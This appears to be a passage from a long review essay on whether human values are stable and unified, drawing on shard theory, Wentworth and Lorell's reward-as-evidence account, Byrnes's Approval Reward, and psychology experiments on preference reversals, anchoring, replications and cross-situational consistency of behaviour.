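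Ruthenis therefore adds a planner, meaning deliberate reasoning that searches for plans to satisfy as many shards as possible, with more weight for the stronger ones. The planner needs goals, but many shards are only habits or reactions, so a person first has to interpret them, which Ruthenis calls compiling. A chess player who likes winning in general turns this into the goal of checkmating her opponent. Someone who panics at spiders may decide that she dislikes spiders, or that the panic is an unwanted reflex she should get rid of. A man taught as a child not to lie may conclude that lying is always wrong, or that honesty is a useful rule for making people happy.

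This makes values more unified, but only in a thin sense. Ruthenis says that a believer who loses her faith and an atheist who finds faith keep the same ultimate aim of satisfying their shards. If everyone has that aim, knowing it doesn't help us predict Ruth's choice of pension. Her compiled values would help, but the spider example shows that the same shards can compile in more than one way. Ruthenis also grants that people often run on habit and that strong shards sometimes overrule the planner. Ruth would then partly unify her values by thinking, and other people might unify theirs less.

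### Finding out what one values

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who tries a thing, finds it dull, and says she only thought she wanted it. She seems to be correcting a belief about her own values, but facts about the world don't determine what anyone should want, so it is unclear what her evidence could be. Wentworth and Lorell propose that people use reward as evidence of what they value, whereas in shard theory reward strengthens the thoughts that came before it.

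They illustrate this with escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tastes some, enjoys them and concludes that they are good. Then he hears that they are ant larvae, feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Next he hears that they are healthy and thinks better of them, although he feels no new reward. Finally, he reflects that his automatic aversion to putting insects in his mouth would have caused the disgust whatever he valued, so he partly restores his opinion of the dish.

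Statisticians call that last step explaining away. Suppose there is a 20% chance that eating larvae conflicts with his values and, independently, a 50% chance that he has the automatic aversion. Either would certainly disgust him, and nothing else would. The chance that he feels disgust is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If he does feel it, the chance of a conflict with his values rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or 33%. If he then becomes certain that he has the aversion, that chance drops back to 20%, because the aversion alone would have disgusted him.

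One reader replied that a person who tries a food and is disappointed has learned about the food. The reader saw little point in asking whether someone who likes escamoles today always liked them, and argued that when an adult is embarrassed by what he lived for at sixteen, his values have changed, as wine changes in the barrel. Wentworth had told another commenter that he and Lorell were making a claim about how the brain models the world. He said that people reason as though they had values to discover, and that whether they do is a separate question.

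In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are real exactly to the extent that her reward signals can be compactly described as the output of one consistent valuation. They compare values to Harry Potter, who doesn't exist, although the books are much easier to predict or summarise with the idea of one boy who appears throughout. They admit that the signals might have no such description, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

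The same standard distinguishes a change in a person's values from a change in their beliefs about those values. Pregnancy may alter a woman's reward signals for years. If two valuations describe the whole record of signals more compactly than one, her values changed. A man who expected to enjoy power may find that he feels squeamish about trampling on people to get it, and realise that he would always have felt that way. His values stayed the same, but he had been wrong about them. Wentworth and Lorell treat the rush from a drug as a fault in the signal, like a television screen that suddenly turns blue.

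It isn't always clear what counts as a fault. One reader imagined a person who loves singing but finds it meaningless during an illness. That person could say that the illness disturbed his reward signals, or that what he values is singing while healthy. His value is stable under the first description but depends on context under the second. Wentworth and Lorell would choose whichever description compressed the record better. That rule is sensible, but nobody can apply it to Ruth without a record of her reward signals. They also insist that people's words and choices are only proxies for their values and sometimes mislead. Their claim is therefore weaker than the unified view, because Ruth could have perfectly unified values by their definition and still express them badly in her speech and shopping.

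Both shard theory and this account look for values in what reward does to the mind. Researchers who model decisions as reinforcement learning often look for them in mental representations of two quantities, the expected value of an action and the intrinsic reward of an outcome. Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that such representations don't fully account for a person's values. Part of Ruth's honesty, for example, might be that it never occurs to her to pad her own mileage claim. She would then have no estimate of the value of padding it.

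### Values that come from other people

Many rewards depend on what other people think, so they may reveal other people's values as well as one's own. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth tries to separate the two by contrasting what people yearn for with what they are told to value. He gives the example of a gay man in a society that condemns gay relationships. The condemnation usually has little effect on his attraction to men, but it may make him ashamed, or lonely because he hides the attraction.

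Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, was the reader who answered with the example of the twelve-year-old girl. He argued that Wentworth was contrasting norms she shrugs off, like kindness, with private desires, like her favourite way of arranging her pillows at night, which she has never discussed with anyone. In his view, this neglected norms that people have made their own, like her taste in clothes.

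Wentworth agreed that tastes borrowed from others can become a person's own values, with one exception. If a twelve-year-old girl seems to long for certain clothes but really longs to be liked, she values being liked, not the clothes. But the two longings probably feel much the same to her, so she may not be able to tell by introspection which one she has.

Another critic compared the gay man with a heroin addict. Both strongly desire something that people around them condemn, so Wentworth's distinction seems to treat them alike. The critic thought they differ in what they want to want, and that a good theory of values should capture this. Wentworth has said elsewhere that a drug rush is a faulty signal, but in the discussion of this post he said that heroin can overwrite a person's values. Both claims could be true, the first of a single dose and the second of a long addiction, but he would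 then need to say when a faulty signal turns into a new value.

Research on norms supports Byrnes's point about internalisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes an adopted norm as a guide to conduct and a standard for judging it, and says that people often become motivated to enforce the norm as well as obey it. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* quotes several scholars who define internalised norms as ends in themselves. These definitions do not explain how someone else's rule becomes one's own goal.

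In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes proposes that an inborn "Approval Reward" explains why people aren't ruthless schemers. He finds existing explanations, including shard theory, wrong or unsatisfying. In his account, people feel good when they are with someone who is paying attention to them and seems pleased. The effect then spreads to similar situations, including those in which they only imagine what that person would think. Someone can therefore feel proud of making an accurate mileage claim even if nobody will ever check it.

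Byrnes thinks this also explains why people want sweets but wish they didn't. Sweets are rewarding, and so is being someone their friends and idols would admire. On his account, most of the desires people endorse are roughly those that would impress the people they look up to. This would also explain why people usually don't mind when their values change over the years, as long as those they look up to would approve.

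Other scholars give approval a similar role. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, since early in human history, approval and disapproval have passed on norms by acting as reward and punishment. These scholars disagree about how much is inborn. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, rejects the prevailing theory that people genetically inherit specialised mental machinery for norms, and argues for a cultural explanation. Byrnes's theory requires at least a small inborn circuit, which he places in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, though he concedes that nobody has identified the cells.

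One reader doubted that approval could explain why people punish rule-breakers. Ruth can win approval by punishing dishonesty only if people already see punishment as a sign that she values honesty. Byrnes suggested that this association began with ordinary quarrels. If two sisters must share a meal and one wants pizza while the other wants sushi, each makes the other's evening worse, and they get angry. Everyone learns from such quarrels that anger shows what a person cares about. Ruth could then report a dishonest colleague, even one she likes, to show people she admires that she cares about honesty.

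### Where the predictions differ

Suppose Ruth moves to a firm where people admire one another for clever expense claims, and she comes to look up to them. If Byrnes is right, padded claims should start to bother her less, even when she is alone or hears about one at a friend's house. Pope and Turner can also expect her to change, because approval is a reward. But they would expect her to change most in situations like those where her colleagues rewarded her, and to keep her old reactions elsewhere.

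Now suppose that her rewards stay the same, but she reads a convincing argument that small frauds hurt the poorest taxpayers. If she has the planner Ruthenis describes, she could apply the argument at once to her expenses, her tax return and what she says to her friends. If she has only shards, the change should come more slowly and in one kind of situation at a time. Wentworth and Lorell predict that if Ruth learned that a new medicine had been making her irritable, she would take her recent annoyance with a colleague as weaker evidence that she dislikes working with him.

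The order of experiences provides another test. In shard theory, order can matter a great deal, because early rewards determine which shards are there to influence later choices. In Wentworth and Lorell's account, a person uses evidence to learn about a fixed quantity, and the rules of probability give the same final answer whatever order the evidence comes in. Two people with the same underlying values who had the same experiences in opposite orders should therefore end up with similar beliefs about what they value. If they reliably ended up far apart, that would count against the account. The comparison is hard to make outside a laboratory, because early experiences can affect which later ones a person has. For example, a child frightened by a dog may avoid the later encounters that would have changed her mind.

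## Experiments on how preferences are expressed

An experimenter can test procedure invariance by asking one person about the same two options in two ways within an hour and checking whether the options come out in the same order both times. Psychologists began with gambles, which have few parts, and an experimenter can set each part exactly.

### Two bets in Las Vegas

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic ran one of the best-known tests on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas and published it in 1973. Players bet with chips worth 25 cents each. Slovic gives this pair of bets as typical:

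| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer | 11/12 chance to win 12 chips | 1/12 chance to lose 24 chips |
| Riskier | 2/12 chance to win 79 chips | 10/12 chance to lose 5 chips |

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, since 11/12 × 12 − 1/12 × 24 = 9 and 2/12 × 79 − 10/12 × 5 = 9. Players first chose the bet they would rather play. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. About half chose the safer bet, but 87% of those players put a higher price on the riskier one.

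Carelessness can't explain this, because careless players would make mistakes in both directions, and only about one in ten of those who chose the riskier bet put a higher price on the safer one. About 88% of all players priced the riskier bet higher, whichever one they had chosen, so knowing a player's choice was almost no help in predicting their prices. If a single preference lay behind both answers, each should have helped predict the other. However, the experimenters had picked bets of equal average value, and choices and prices would surely agree more often if one bet were plainly better.

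People who stick to such answers can lose money. Suppose a player prices the safer bet at 8 chips and the riskier one at 14. An experimenter sells her the riskier bet for 14 chips, lets her swap it for the safer one, which she prefers, and buys that back for 8. She is now 6 chips poorer without having played either bet, and the experimenter can start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic had already shown in 1971 that some people would keep making such losing trades.

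The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that these results threatened the theory that people choose whatever they value most. In 1979 they set out to discredit the results as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including that participants might behave oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. In their own experiments they offered stronger incentives, let people say that they had no preference, and put economists in charge. To their surprise, the reversals persisted. Another economist, Robert Reilly, put the money on the desk in front of each participant, which made reversals somewhat less frequent, but they were still common.

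Chu and Chu (1990) and Cox and Grether (1994) eventually eliminated preference reversals by using markets in which people traded repeatedly, saw the results, and paid heavily for inconsistency. The markets may have helped people discover what they wanted, but they could also have taught people to give consistent answers regardless of what they wanted. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know whether people who started with different inconsistencies all ended up with the preferences one would expect from their tastes. In any case, people rarely get such training outside a market. Someone deciding whether to report a colleague for padding mileage claims, for example, is unlikely to face that choice dozens of times and lose money whenever their decisions conflict.

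### Why choices and prices disagree

A player who reverses may have preferences that form a cycle, or she may name prices that don't match her choices. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman distinguished between these explanations in 1990 by adding a sum of cash as a third option. Suppose Ruth prefers the safer bet but prices it at $2 and the riskier one at $5. The experimenter also offers her a choice between each bet and $3.50.

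If she takes the riskier bet over the cash, and the cash over the safer bet, her choices are circular. If she takes the cash over both bets, her choices are consistent, but the $5 price is too high because she turned down that bet for less than $5. If she takes both bets over the cash, the $2 price is too low. If she takes the safer bet over the cash, and the cash over the riskier bet, both prices are wrong.

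Reversals occurred at the usual rate of 40 to 50%. Only 10% of them involved circular preferences, while the other 90% violated procedure invariance. Nearly two-thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet alone. So a researcher who had asked only for choices would have found a consistent order of preference in most people who reversed. This gives some support to the view that people have stable preferences, but it leaves open whether choices rather than prices are the true measure of them, and Tversky and his colleagues were careful not to assume that they are.

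Their explanation is scale compatibility, the idea that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Someone naming a price in dollars tends to start from the prize, which is also in dollars, and adjust down too little for the chance of losing. If this is right, reversals should be less common when the prize isn't money. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky tried prizes such as a week's pass to the local cinemas or dinner for two, and reversals fell from 41% to 24%. Compatibility therefore explains a good part of the effect, but something else must cause the rest.

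Preferences also reverse when no risk is involved. When people chose between $1,600 in a year and a half and $2,500 in five years, 74% took the earlier payment. When they stated the smallest immediate sum they would accept in place of each, 75% put a higher value on the later one. In another experiment, a computer recorded how long people looked at each part of a bet. People whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when setting a price than when choosing, while the others spent about the same share in both tasks.

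Choosing between options has its own bias, towards whichever feature seems most important. In one experiment, 67% of people chose a road-safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other participants saw the same figures with one missing, and filled in the number that would make the programmes equally good. For example, someone who wrote that the programme that saved more lives would be as good as its rival at a cost of $40 million implied that she would reject it at its actual cost of $55 million. Only 4% of these answers favoured the programme that most of the first group had chosen.

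Tversky, Sattath and Slovic suggested that people who have to choose look for a good reason, such as "it saves more lives". People who have to give a number must decide how many dollars a life is worth. Similarly, Irwin and colleagues found that 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer. Economists use answers like these to decide how much a wetland or a clean river is worth to the public. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore proposed that survey designers should openly help people build a value they can defend, rather than claim to uncover an existing one.

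### The last two digits of a number

The amount people are willing to pay may also depend on numbers that have nothing to do with the goods. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. Then they stated the most they would pay for each, knowing that they might have to buy one of the products. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered an average of $16.

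Psychologists call such a number an anchor. The students' prices still made sense relative to one another, since more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. In their explanation, a student has no exact price for ordinary wine but would find anything from $5 to $30 acceptable. If her digits are 25, she might arbitrarily accept $25. To stay consistent, she then has to price the better wine above $25. After a few such answers, she appears to have stable preferences.

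A person's answers might be consistent only because she remembers her earlier ones, so their consistency doesn't establish that her values are stable. The evidence that the students' ranking of the goods was stable is also fairly weak. Hardly anyone would prefer the worse of two wines, so these comparisons can't show whether the students had a firm ranking of goods as different as wine and chocolates.

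People might not know what a keyboard costs, so another experiment used something with no market price. Participants heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones and said whether they would listen again for a payment of 10 cents or, in another group, 50 cents. Then they named the payment they would need to hear sounds of various lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10. A group that was not given a price first asked for about 44 cents. Hearing more of the noise did not weaken the effect.

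### Repeating the anchoring experiments

Later researchers found much less anchoring. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, had a computer generate the anchors and asked 79 students how much money they would accept for goods such as a keyboard, a calculator and chocolates. Only the calculator showed a statistically significant correlation between anchor and price. There may still have been a small effect, because for all six goods, students with the highest anchors asked for more than those with the lowest, which is unlikely to happen by chance. When the researchers asked other students how much they would pay, the correlations were all close to zero. The researchers also found no anchoring for lotteries.

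One apparent failure to repeat the original result was less informative. Maniadis, Tufano and List reran the noise experiment and found an effect about half as large, which they could not distinguish from zero. Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, pointed out that the data were also compatible with an effect larger than the original one. Nearly half of the prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for low anchors to pull them down. Simonsohn also repeats the social security experiment with his own students every year and reports that it works.

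Ioannidis, Offerman and Sloof (2020), in *On the effect of anchoring on valuations*, made it as obvious as possible that the anchor was meaningless. Each of 316 participants rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for it, and then named their lowest selling price. The half with higher anchors asked for €6.07 on average and the half with lower anchors for €5.79, a difference that chance could easily produce. The sample was large enough that the researchers would almost certainly have detected an effect of the size they were looking for.

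Ioannidis and colleagues then compared 19 studies in which the answers had real consequences. Anchors had an effect when they were informative or when participants could mistake them for information, and the effect was larger for unfamiliar goods. Social security numbers could be mistaken for information, since about a third of the participants in an earlier experiment thought theirs was informative. When the anchor was transparently random, the average effect was close to zero, though that result comes from only two papers, one of them their own.

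*Anchoring in Economics*, by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, is the largest of these reviews and seems to disagree. It combined 53 studies and found a moderate effect overall, and some effect even for random anchors. The table compares the correlations between anchor and price.

| Evidence | Kind of anchor | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ariely and colleagues, six goods | Social security digits | 0.32 to 0.52 |
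| Fudenberg and colleagues, selling six goods | Computer-generated number | −0.11 to 0.21 |
| Li and colleagues, all 53 studies | Mixed | 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.34) |
| Li and colleagues, 23 studies | Random | 0.21 |
| Li and colleagues, 10 studies | Related to the good | 0.42 |

Much of the disagreement is about how to classify the anchors. Li and colleagues count social security digits as random because the digits are in fact random, whereas Ioannidis and colleagues consider what participants might have believed about them. A correlation of 0.27 means the anchor accounts for only about 7% of the variation in people's prices. The individual results differ far more than chance would produce, so no single average describes them well. Li and colleagues warn that small studies with weak effects may have gone unpublished, in which case the true average is lower.

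The claim that almost any number can set what people will pay has not held up. People more likely have a rough idea of what a thing is worth to them and look for hints to make it more precise. After the participants with the dice had traded wine, their prices differed from their trading group's mean by €1.64 on average, down from €2.06. They may have used the other traders' offers to guess what the bottle cost in a shop.

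### Ready answers and worked-out ones

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff described a range of positions on how much people know about what they want. At one end, people have articulated values, with a ready answer to almost any question, so a researcher need only ask clearly. At the other end, they have only a few basic values, from which they must infer the answer to each specific question. *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) takes a position near the second end, arguing that nobody can know what they want in every possible situation. When making these inferences, people look for cues, which may be helpful, indifferent or manipulative.

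Fischhoff's position allows people to be at different points on the range for different questions. People are more likely to have articulated values when the issue is familiar, when enough is at stake to make thinking worthwhile, when they have practised the decision and lived with the results, and when they face it in a single stable role. Ruth has decided hundreds of times whether to pay a mileage claim without a receipt, and her job depends on it, so she probably has a ready answer. She has never chosen between pension funds, and she might want one thing as an employee and another as a mother.

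*Cognitive Processes in Stated Preference Methods* (Fischhoff, 2006) divides answering a survey into several steps. The researcher must specify the question, and the respondent must understand its terms, work out a value from more basic ones and express it in a public form. The Las Vegas players may have erred only in the last step, knowing how much they liked each bet but translating that badly into chips. If so, they broke procedure invariance without constructing the preference itself.

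Itamar Simonson went further, arguing that people have inherent preferences, which are dispositions to like or dislike things that don't depend on how anyone asks about them and may lie dormant until people encounter those things. Someone who has never eaten a mango can't say what one is worth to her, so an experimenter can easily influence her answer. After a few mangoes, she will know whether she likes them, and the experimenter will have less influence. Simonson also stressed that absolute values are hard to judge, which would explain why the students were sure that one wine was better but unsure what either was worth.

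The noise experiment is evidence against his view, since repeated exposure to the scream did not remove the influence of the anchor. But people's dislike of a noise may stay constant even if they have no good way to express it in cents. Ariely and colleagues report that the pattern isn't limited to cash prices, so money can't be the only difficulty. People may still know what they like but struggle to convert it into any other unit.

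### When context contains information

Ruth's choice of pension could depend on small details of the form even if she reasoned perfectly. In *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue that the wording of a question, the preselected option and the other options on the list often contain real information, which a sensible person uses when she knows little about the choice.

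People rate a medical treatment higher if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die. The statements are logically equivalent, but speakers are more likely to mention survival if the new treatment saves more patients than the old one. Similarly, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full. A listener who prefers the treatment with "90% survival" has therefore inferred something from the wording about how it compares with others. When experimenters prevented listeners from drawing such inferences, the wording mattered less.

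Preselected options work in a similar way. Participants who were asked to imagine setting policy on organ donation were more likely to make donation the default if they were willing to donate themselves or thought that others should. Participants who were instead shown a policy took a donation default to mean that the policymakers favoured donating. If Ruth's pension provider has already ticked the fund without oil companies, she may reasonably take that as advice.

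In another study, participants proposed salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had better university grades, and the other had written 70 programs instead of 10 in a programming language that the experimenters had invented. The candidate with better grades received higher offers when each participant saw only one candidate, but the more experienced one received higher offers when participants saw both. Participants also estimated how many programs a typical applicant writes, and their estimates varied with which candidates they had seen. When the researchers gave these estimates to new participants, who each judged a single candidate, the same reversal in offers appeared. Different beliefs about the applicants were therefore enough to produce what looks like a reversal of preference, without any change in how much people cared about grades and experience.

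This weakens one argument for the construction view. Ruth may have stable concerns for nature and money, yet choose a different fund on a different form because each form gives her different information. The provider could test this by telling her that a computer had ticked one of the boxes at random. If the tick still influenced her, she would not be treating it as advice. The experiment with the ten-sided die was a similar test, and the influence almost disappeared.

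But information explains the Las Vegas reversals much less well. The players could see every probability and payoff, and being asked for a price instead of a choice told them nothing new about the bets. They probably weren't raising their prices as a bargaining tactic either, since Grether and Plott had checked for that. Preference reversals are therefore better evidence than anchoring that people construct their preferences. McKenzie and colleagues don't claim that people do this entirely rationally, and they report that adding a third option to a list changes choices somewhat more than their kind of explanation predicts.

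### Choosing without a common scale

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, argue that there is no single measure, such as utility or happiness, into which people convert everything they care about. Most theories of choice assume there is one. Walasek and Brown imagine a university choosing between a candidate with a citation score of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and another with a citation score of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. In their view, there is no further quantity, such as "academic quality", by which to decide whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in citations outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

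Walasek and Brown think that people compare options with respect to a "covering value", which depends on their goals, motives or current state. For example, a committee choosing between a better researcher and a better teacher can pick either one, depending on which value it applies. If a person tries to combine several values without a common scale, she can use only how the options rank on each value. Walasek and Brown note that Arrow's theorem about voting then applies to one person's choices, with values in place of voters, so some inconsistency is unavoidable.

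A person's choices can go round in a circle even when their values, and their rule for combining them, are stable. Suppose Ruth has three job offers, A, B and C, and cares equally about pay, hours and interesting work. She ranks them A, B, C on pay, B, C, A on hours, and C, A, B on interest. If she compares two jobs at a time and prefers the one that is better on at least two of the three, she will take A over B, B over C, and C over A.

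Circular choices are therefore poor evidence that someone lacks stable values. The example supports a version of the several-latents view in which people have lasting values but no fixed weights for trading one against another. Walasek and Brown admit that they can't prove there is no common currency, and claim only that several findings would be less puzzling without one. They also leave gambles out of their argument because critics consider gambles unlike everyday choices. That difference may explain why Tversky and his colleagues found so few circular choices, since all the prizes in their gambles were money and participants had fewer different values to reconcile.

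### From gambles to honesty

People rarely, if ever, bet on unusual gambles, but they have dealt with honesty and loyalty since childhood. On Fischhoff's conditions, their views about honesty and loyalty should be more settled. Some recent evidence suggests that they are. In *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026), 148 people judged ten life values, such as benevolence, security and power, in two ways. They ranked all ten, and they also picked the most and least important from sets of five or six. The two methods gave largely the same results.

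This was an easier test of procedure invariance than the one in Las Vegas. In both tasks, participants compared values with one another and never set a price, so scale compatibility gives no strong reason to expect a reversal. They also did both tasks in one short session. Even so, other participants who ranked the values twice within minutes did not reproduce their rankings exactly. Liang and colleagues found that repeated choices of best and worst gave more stable results.

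People can also say that benevolence matters more than power without giving anything up. According to *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Clive Seligman and Albert Katz proposed that people have a fairly stable ranking of values in the abstract but rebuild it when a specific issue comes up. For *Stable or dynamic value importance*, Howes and Gifford (2009) sent 276 residents a realistic story about an environmental dispute in which values conflicted. The importance people gave a value depended on the situation, and the size of this effect depended on how strongly they already held the value. The context-indexed view predicts such shifts, but so does the idea that people work out specific answers from basic values.

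The road-safety experiment is probably the best guide to moral questions. The difference between 67% and 4% is larger than most of the differences in the gambling experiments, even though the subject was human life. Participants were asked how much money a life was worth, and they seem not to have had a fixed rate of exchange, which could explain the result even if they already cared about human life. Similarly, Ruth's honesty and her loyalty to a colleague may be equally real and long-standing. If someone asks whether she would report him for a false claim, honesty gives her a reason to say yes. But if she is asked how large the claim would have to be before she would report him, she must invent a figure, and it may imply that she would have let the same claim pass.

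Some people refuse to name a figure at all. Psychologists say people have a protected value when they think something, such as a species or an unspoiled forest, should not be given up for any benefit. Some philosophers think that putting a price on a friendship already damages it. Someone who really follows a rule against such trades will give the same answer however an experimenter asks, so her protected values should be unusually stable. But she can't follow the rule when two protected values conflict. If Ruth refuses ever to tolerate dishonesty or betray a friend, she can't keep to both when a friend pads his mileage claim, and her answer may again depend on how she is asked.

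## Behaviour across situations

Ruth once reported a man she liked for padding his mileage claims. If a general concern for honesty led her to do it, that act should help predict whether she would return extra change in a shop or admit scraping a neighbour's car. Since the 1920s, psychologists have measured how well one act predicts another, and have usually found that it does so rather badly.

### Children with a chance to cheat

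Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May published the first large test in 1928. They gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal when it seemed safe, in classrooms, at home, at parties and in athletic contests. In one test, the researchers secretly copied the children's answers, then returned the papers with a key and asked the children to mark their own work. In another, children had to put marks inside small circles with their eyes shut. This is so difficult that a high score meant a child had peeked.

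The children behaved differently depending on who was watching. Time magazine reported on May's early tests of 245 pupils at a Manhattan school, where 3% cheated under close supervision and pupils passed notes once the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention. A child who cheated on one kind of test was only somewhat more likely than others to cheat on another kind, with an average correlation of about 0.23. If half the children cheat on each of two tests, a correlation of 0.23 means that about 62 in 100 either cheat on both or cheat on neither, compared with 50 if cheating on one test is unrelated to cheating on the other. Children were much more consistent when they had the same kind of opportunity again, such as a second chance to copy from an answer key.

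Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is a collection of specific habits. Roger Burton reanalysed their results in 1963 and also found a modest general tendency to honesty. Motives complicate both interpretations. A child who cheats at spelling but not at running may have no general attitude to honesty, or may care more about marks than about races.

Theodore Newcomb found even less consistency among boys at a summer camp, using daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at table and how much of the time he played alone. Walter Mischel's 2004 review, *Integrative Science of the Person*, reports that the average correlation across situations was about 0.14, and that this shocked Newcomb so much that he eventually switched to social psychology.

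Mischel had collected decades of such results in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that measures of broad traits seldom correlated above about 0.30 with what people did in a particular situation, and argued that psychologists shouldn't use broad traits to explain single acts. Many readers took him to mean that only situations matter, but in 1973 he complained that they had misunderstood the book, and he called it wasteful to set the person against the situation (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character*, 2016).

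### Hurried seminarians and a lucky dime

Other psychologists changed the situation to see how much people's conduct would change. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to another building to give a short talk. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. Five of the eight students with time to spare offered some help (63%), as did ten of the 22 who were told to go straight over (45%), but only one of the ten who were told they were late (10%).

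Of the students who were going to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, 53% helped, compared with 29% of those who were going to speak about jobs for seminary graduates. With only 40 people, chance could easily produce that difference, but we can't rule out a real effect either. Questionnaires about the students' religion didn't predict who would help, but among those who helped, the most orthodox believers were more likely to insist on staying with the man, or on taking him for coffee, after he had said he was fine.

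In this famous demonstration of the power of situations, the correlation between hurry and helping was only 0.37, not much above the 0.30 that Mischel found disappointing for traits. The hurried students may still have cared. Some said they hadn't taken in the man's distress until they thought about it afterwards. Others arrived looking anxious, and seem to have kept going because the experimenter was relying on them. Darley and Batson attribute their behaviour to "conflict, rather than callousness", which fits the several-latents view quite well.

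Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported a much larger effect in 1972. Some people using a payphone found a dime in the coin return, and soon afterwards a woman dropped papers nearby. Of those who had found a dime, 88% helped her pick them up, compared with 4% of the others.

That result now looks doubtful. In 1975 Levin and Isen reported that people who found a dime were also more likely to post a lost letter, but a 1976 replication found no such difference, according to FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping*, an entry in an atlas of replications. *Feeling Good and Helping* describes two more field studies that did not support a link between small windfalls and helping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes problems replicating the phone-booth study, but also that many other experiments on mood and helping found a similar pattern. FORRT's *Studies published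 in the 1970s* lists neither the phone-booth study nor the seminary experiment, but it covers only 64 studies, so other researchers may still have repeated them.

The evidence that bystanders affect one another is much broader. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's screams from the next room. 70% of those who were alone tried to help, compared with only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored the noise. *The Bystander-Effect*, a meta-analysis that pools the results of many studies, confirms that people are less likely to help when others are present. The effect is weaker when the bystanders know one another.

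Richard Philpot and colleagues (2019) analysed 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of the incidents, but most bystanders did not. On average, about 16 were present and fewer than four intervened.

*To what degree do situational influences explain spontaneous helping behaviour* (Lefevor, Fowers and colleagues, 2017) combined 286 effects from experiments with 46,705 participants. Situations affected helping as expected, but many people helped even when the experimenters discouraged it, and many failed to help when the experimenters encouraged it. Lefevor and colleagues infer that situations can't explain all helping. This is probably true, but people in the same experimental condition may also differ because one has a headache or is late for a train, so the remaining variation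 need not come from character.

To find out how consistent people's behaviour is across situations, researchers have to observe the same people more than once. In the seminary and phone-booth experiments, they observed each person only once. Hurry could have made all the seminarians less helpful while leaving the kindest still more likely to help than the rest.

### What an average can predict

Seymour Epstein argued that single acts are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. A person may act differently because they are tired on Monday or around other people on Tuesday, but over many days such influences tend to cancel out. *The Person-Situation Debate*, a textbook chapter published by W. W. Norton, compares this to students measuring a distance with metre sticks. They sometimes lay the sticks too close together and sometimes too far apart, so their errors tend to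 cancel out.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of the improvement. If any two single acts correlate at r, two separate averages of k acts each correlate at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

When r is 0.20 and k is 20, this comes to 4 / 4.8, or about 0.83. A correlation of 0.20 means that lasting differences between people account for 20% of the variation in single acts, and the particulars of each occasion account for the other 80%. Averaging 20 acts leaves the 20% unchanged but divides the 80% by 20, reducing it to 4% of the original variation. Lasting differences then account for 20/24, or about 0.83, of the variation in the averages.

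The table applies the formula to the correlations that Newcomb and Hartshorne and May found for single measures.

| Acts in each average | Newcomb (r = 0.14) | r = 0.20 | Hartshorne and May (r = 0.23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

So low correlations between single acts don't refute the unified view, as the earlier calculation with batches of 101 acts also suggested. But an average predicts another average far better than it predicts the next act. Even someone who knew Ruth's long-run average exactly could predict any one act with a correlation of only √0.20, or about 0.45. Her employer could estimate fairly well how many careless claims she will approve in a year, but a friend could predict much less accurately whether she will keep one particular secret.

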